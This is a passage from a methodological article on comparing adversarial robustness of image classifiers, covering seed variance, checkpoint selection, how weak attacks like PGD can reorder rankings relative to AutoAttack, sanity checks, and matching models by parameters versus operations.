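This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. When one seed scores higher than another, the difference is therefore mostly chance on those particular test images. But this pattern did not hold for very short or unstable training, where some runs really were better than others. Jordan did not study adversarial training, which is often unstable, so assuming that one run is enough would be risky.

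Le and Cao found an extreme case of variation between seeds using a stricter measure, certified robustness. A network has certified robustness on an image if a program can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. Le and Cao trained ten small ResNets on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.057 points for clean accuracy but 28.9 points for certified robustness at a budget of 0.007. Seeds that did well on half of the 100 test images also did well on the other half, so the choice of images doesn't explain the differences.

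These networks had no adversarial training, and a failed proof does not mean that an attack exists, so the figure does not apply to AutoAttack scores. It is still a reason to be cautious about DeiT-S's 4.3-point lead at a budget of 0.001 after standard training. That lead also comes from one run per network.

Choosing which checkpoint to evaluate can add a small bias. Debenedetti and colleagues kept the epoch that scored best on the test set under a one-step attack, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Singh and colleagues avoided this bias by using 4,000 separate images to choose the checkpoint.

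### When a weak attack changes the order

A weak attack does not always overstate the robustness of two networks equally, so it can change their order. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a reversal between two sizes of XCiT, both trained with a one-step attack:

| Test at 4/255 | XCiT, 46 million parameters | XCiT, 104 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 51.50% | 52.22% |
| First attack in AutoAttack | 47.58% | 46.14% |
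| Full AutoAttack | 45.24% | 43.78% |

With PGD-10 alone, the researchers would have concluded that the larger network was more robust, but it did not lead under AutoAttack until they retrained it with two attack steps.

More PGD steps do not necessarily solve the problem, because extra steps can have little effect even when a stronger attack would lower accuracy much further. In Bai and colleagues' test, going from 50 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by 0.21 points for the ReLU ResNet-50 and by at most 0.02 for the two GELU networks. AutoAttack lowered it by another 5.9 points for the ReLU network and 4.8 for each of the GELU networks. For some side experiments, Singh and colleagues used a single attack that needs less compute, and they estimate that it was off by 1 to 2 points, which is as large as many of the gaps in question.

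In the first of two checks on AutoAttack's reliability against XCiT-S12, Debenedetti and colleagues raised the perturbation budget, epsilon. True robust accuracy cannot rise as epsilon grows, and it should eventually reach zero, so a measured rise or a plateau well above zero would suggest that the attack is failing. XCiT-S12's measured accuracy fell smoothly and was close to zero at 16/255.

They then looked at what each part of AutoAttack contributed. If misleading gradients had stopped the other attacks, the gradient-free Square Attack should have broken some of the images they missed. Of the 5,000 images, 2,345 survived both versions of PGD. FAB broke one more, and Square Attack broke none of the remaining 2,344. (That would be an accuracy of 46.9%, while their tables give 41.78% for this network, so the count may come from another version of it.)

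RobustBench now automates the second check by issuing a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, or ten images in 5,000. Croce and colleagues added the warning after AutoAttack reduced one network's accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%. Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of that drop, and running it with thirty restarts lowered the accuracy to 7.4%.

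Passing these checks makes a serious error unlikely but does not rule one out. A comparison also needs the checks on both networks, because an attack that works better on one would skew the result. Debenedetti and colleagues did run one further test on both XCiT-S12 and the GELU ResNet-50. They started PGD from twenty random points on each of 32 images, and for both networks it reached almost the same loss from every starting point.

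### Parameters, operations and training cost

Two networks can match in size by one measure and not by another. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S are a good example, here with Singh and colleagues' 300-epoch recipe:

| Measure | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 28.59 million | 22.05 million | ConvNeXt-T has 30% more |
| Operations per image (FLOPs) | 4.47 billion | 4.61 billion | ViT-S needs 3% more |
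| Operations per image with convolutional stem | 4.60 billion | 4.99 billion | ViT-S needs 8% more |
| Passes per training image | 900 | 900 | equal |

The parameter count determines how much memory the weights take, while FLOPs measure the computation for one image. The two can diverge because a network applies the same weight at many positions. ConvNeXt-T has many of its weights in late stages with a small grid, where each weight is used in relatively few calculations.

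Whether models are matched by parameters or by operations could matter a great deal. At 50 epochs without the stem, going from ViT-S to ViT-M added 8.0 points of robust accuracy for 76% more parameters. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale suggests that a ViT with as many parameters as ConvNeXt-T would gain about 3.7 points over ViT-S, half of ConvNeXt-T's 7.3-point lead. But it would then need about 5.9 billion operations per image, a third more than ConvNeXt-T. This estimate is rough, partly because ViT-M started from weights trained with a newer recipe.

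Training compute is a third measure. Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch ConvNeXt-T took 150 passes through the network per training image, and Debenedetti and colleagues' network took 220, so the more robust network also needed fewer passes. But these counts leave out the standard training that produced the starting weights. For ViT-S, the 300-epoch DeiT recipe would add about 300 passes, twice as many as 50 epochs of two-step adversarial training. A developer who downloads the weights can reasonably ignore those passes, but a comparison of total training compute should include them.

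The test resolution also changes how much computation a network needs. Both small networks with a stem did best at 288 × 288 pixels. An image of that size has 65% more pixels than one at 224 × 224, and the number of operations grows at least roughly in proportion.

### What a comparison should report

- The exact test images and the result for each one, so that others can run a paired test.
- The number of training runs per architecture, the spread of their scores and the number that collapsed.
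- The rule for choosing the checkpoint, and the images used for that choice.
- The accuracy of both networks after each part of the attack, and at several budgets.
- Parameters, operations per image at the test resolution, and training passes with and without pretraining.
- Every recipe setting that differs, and how many settings the researchers tried for each architecture.
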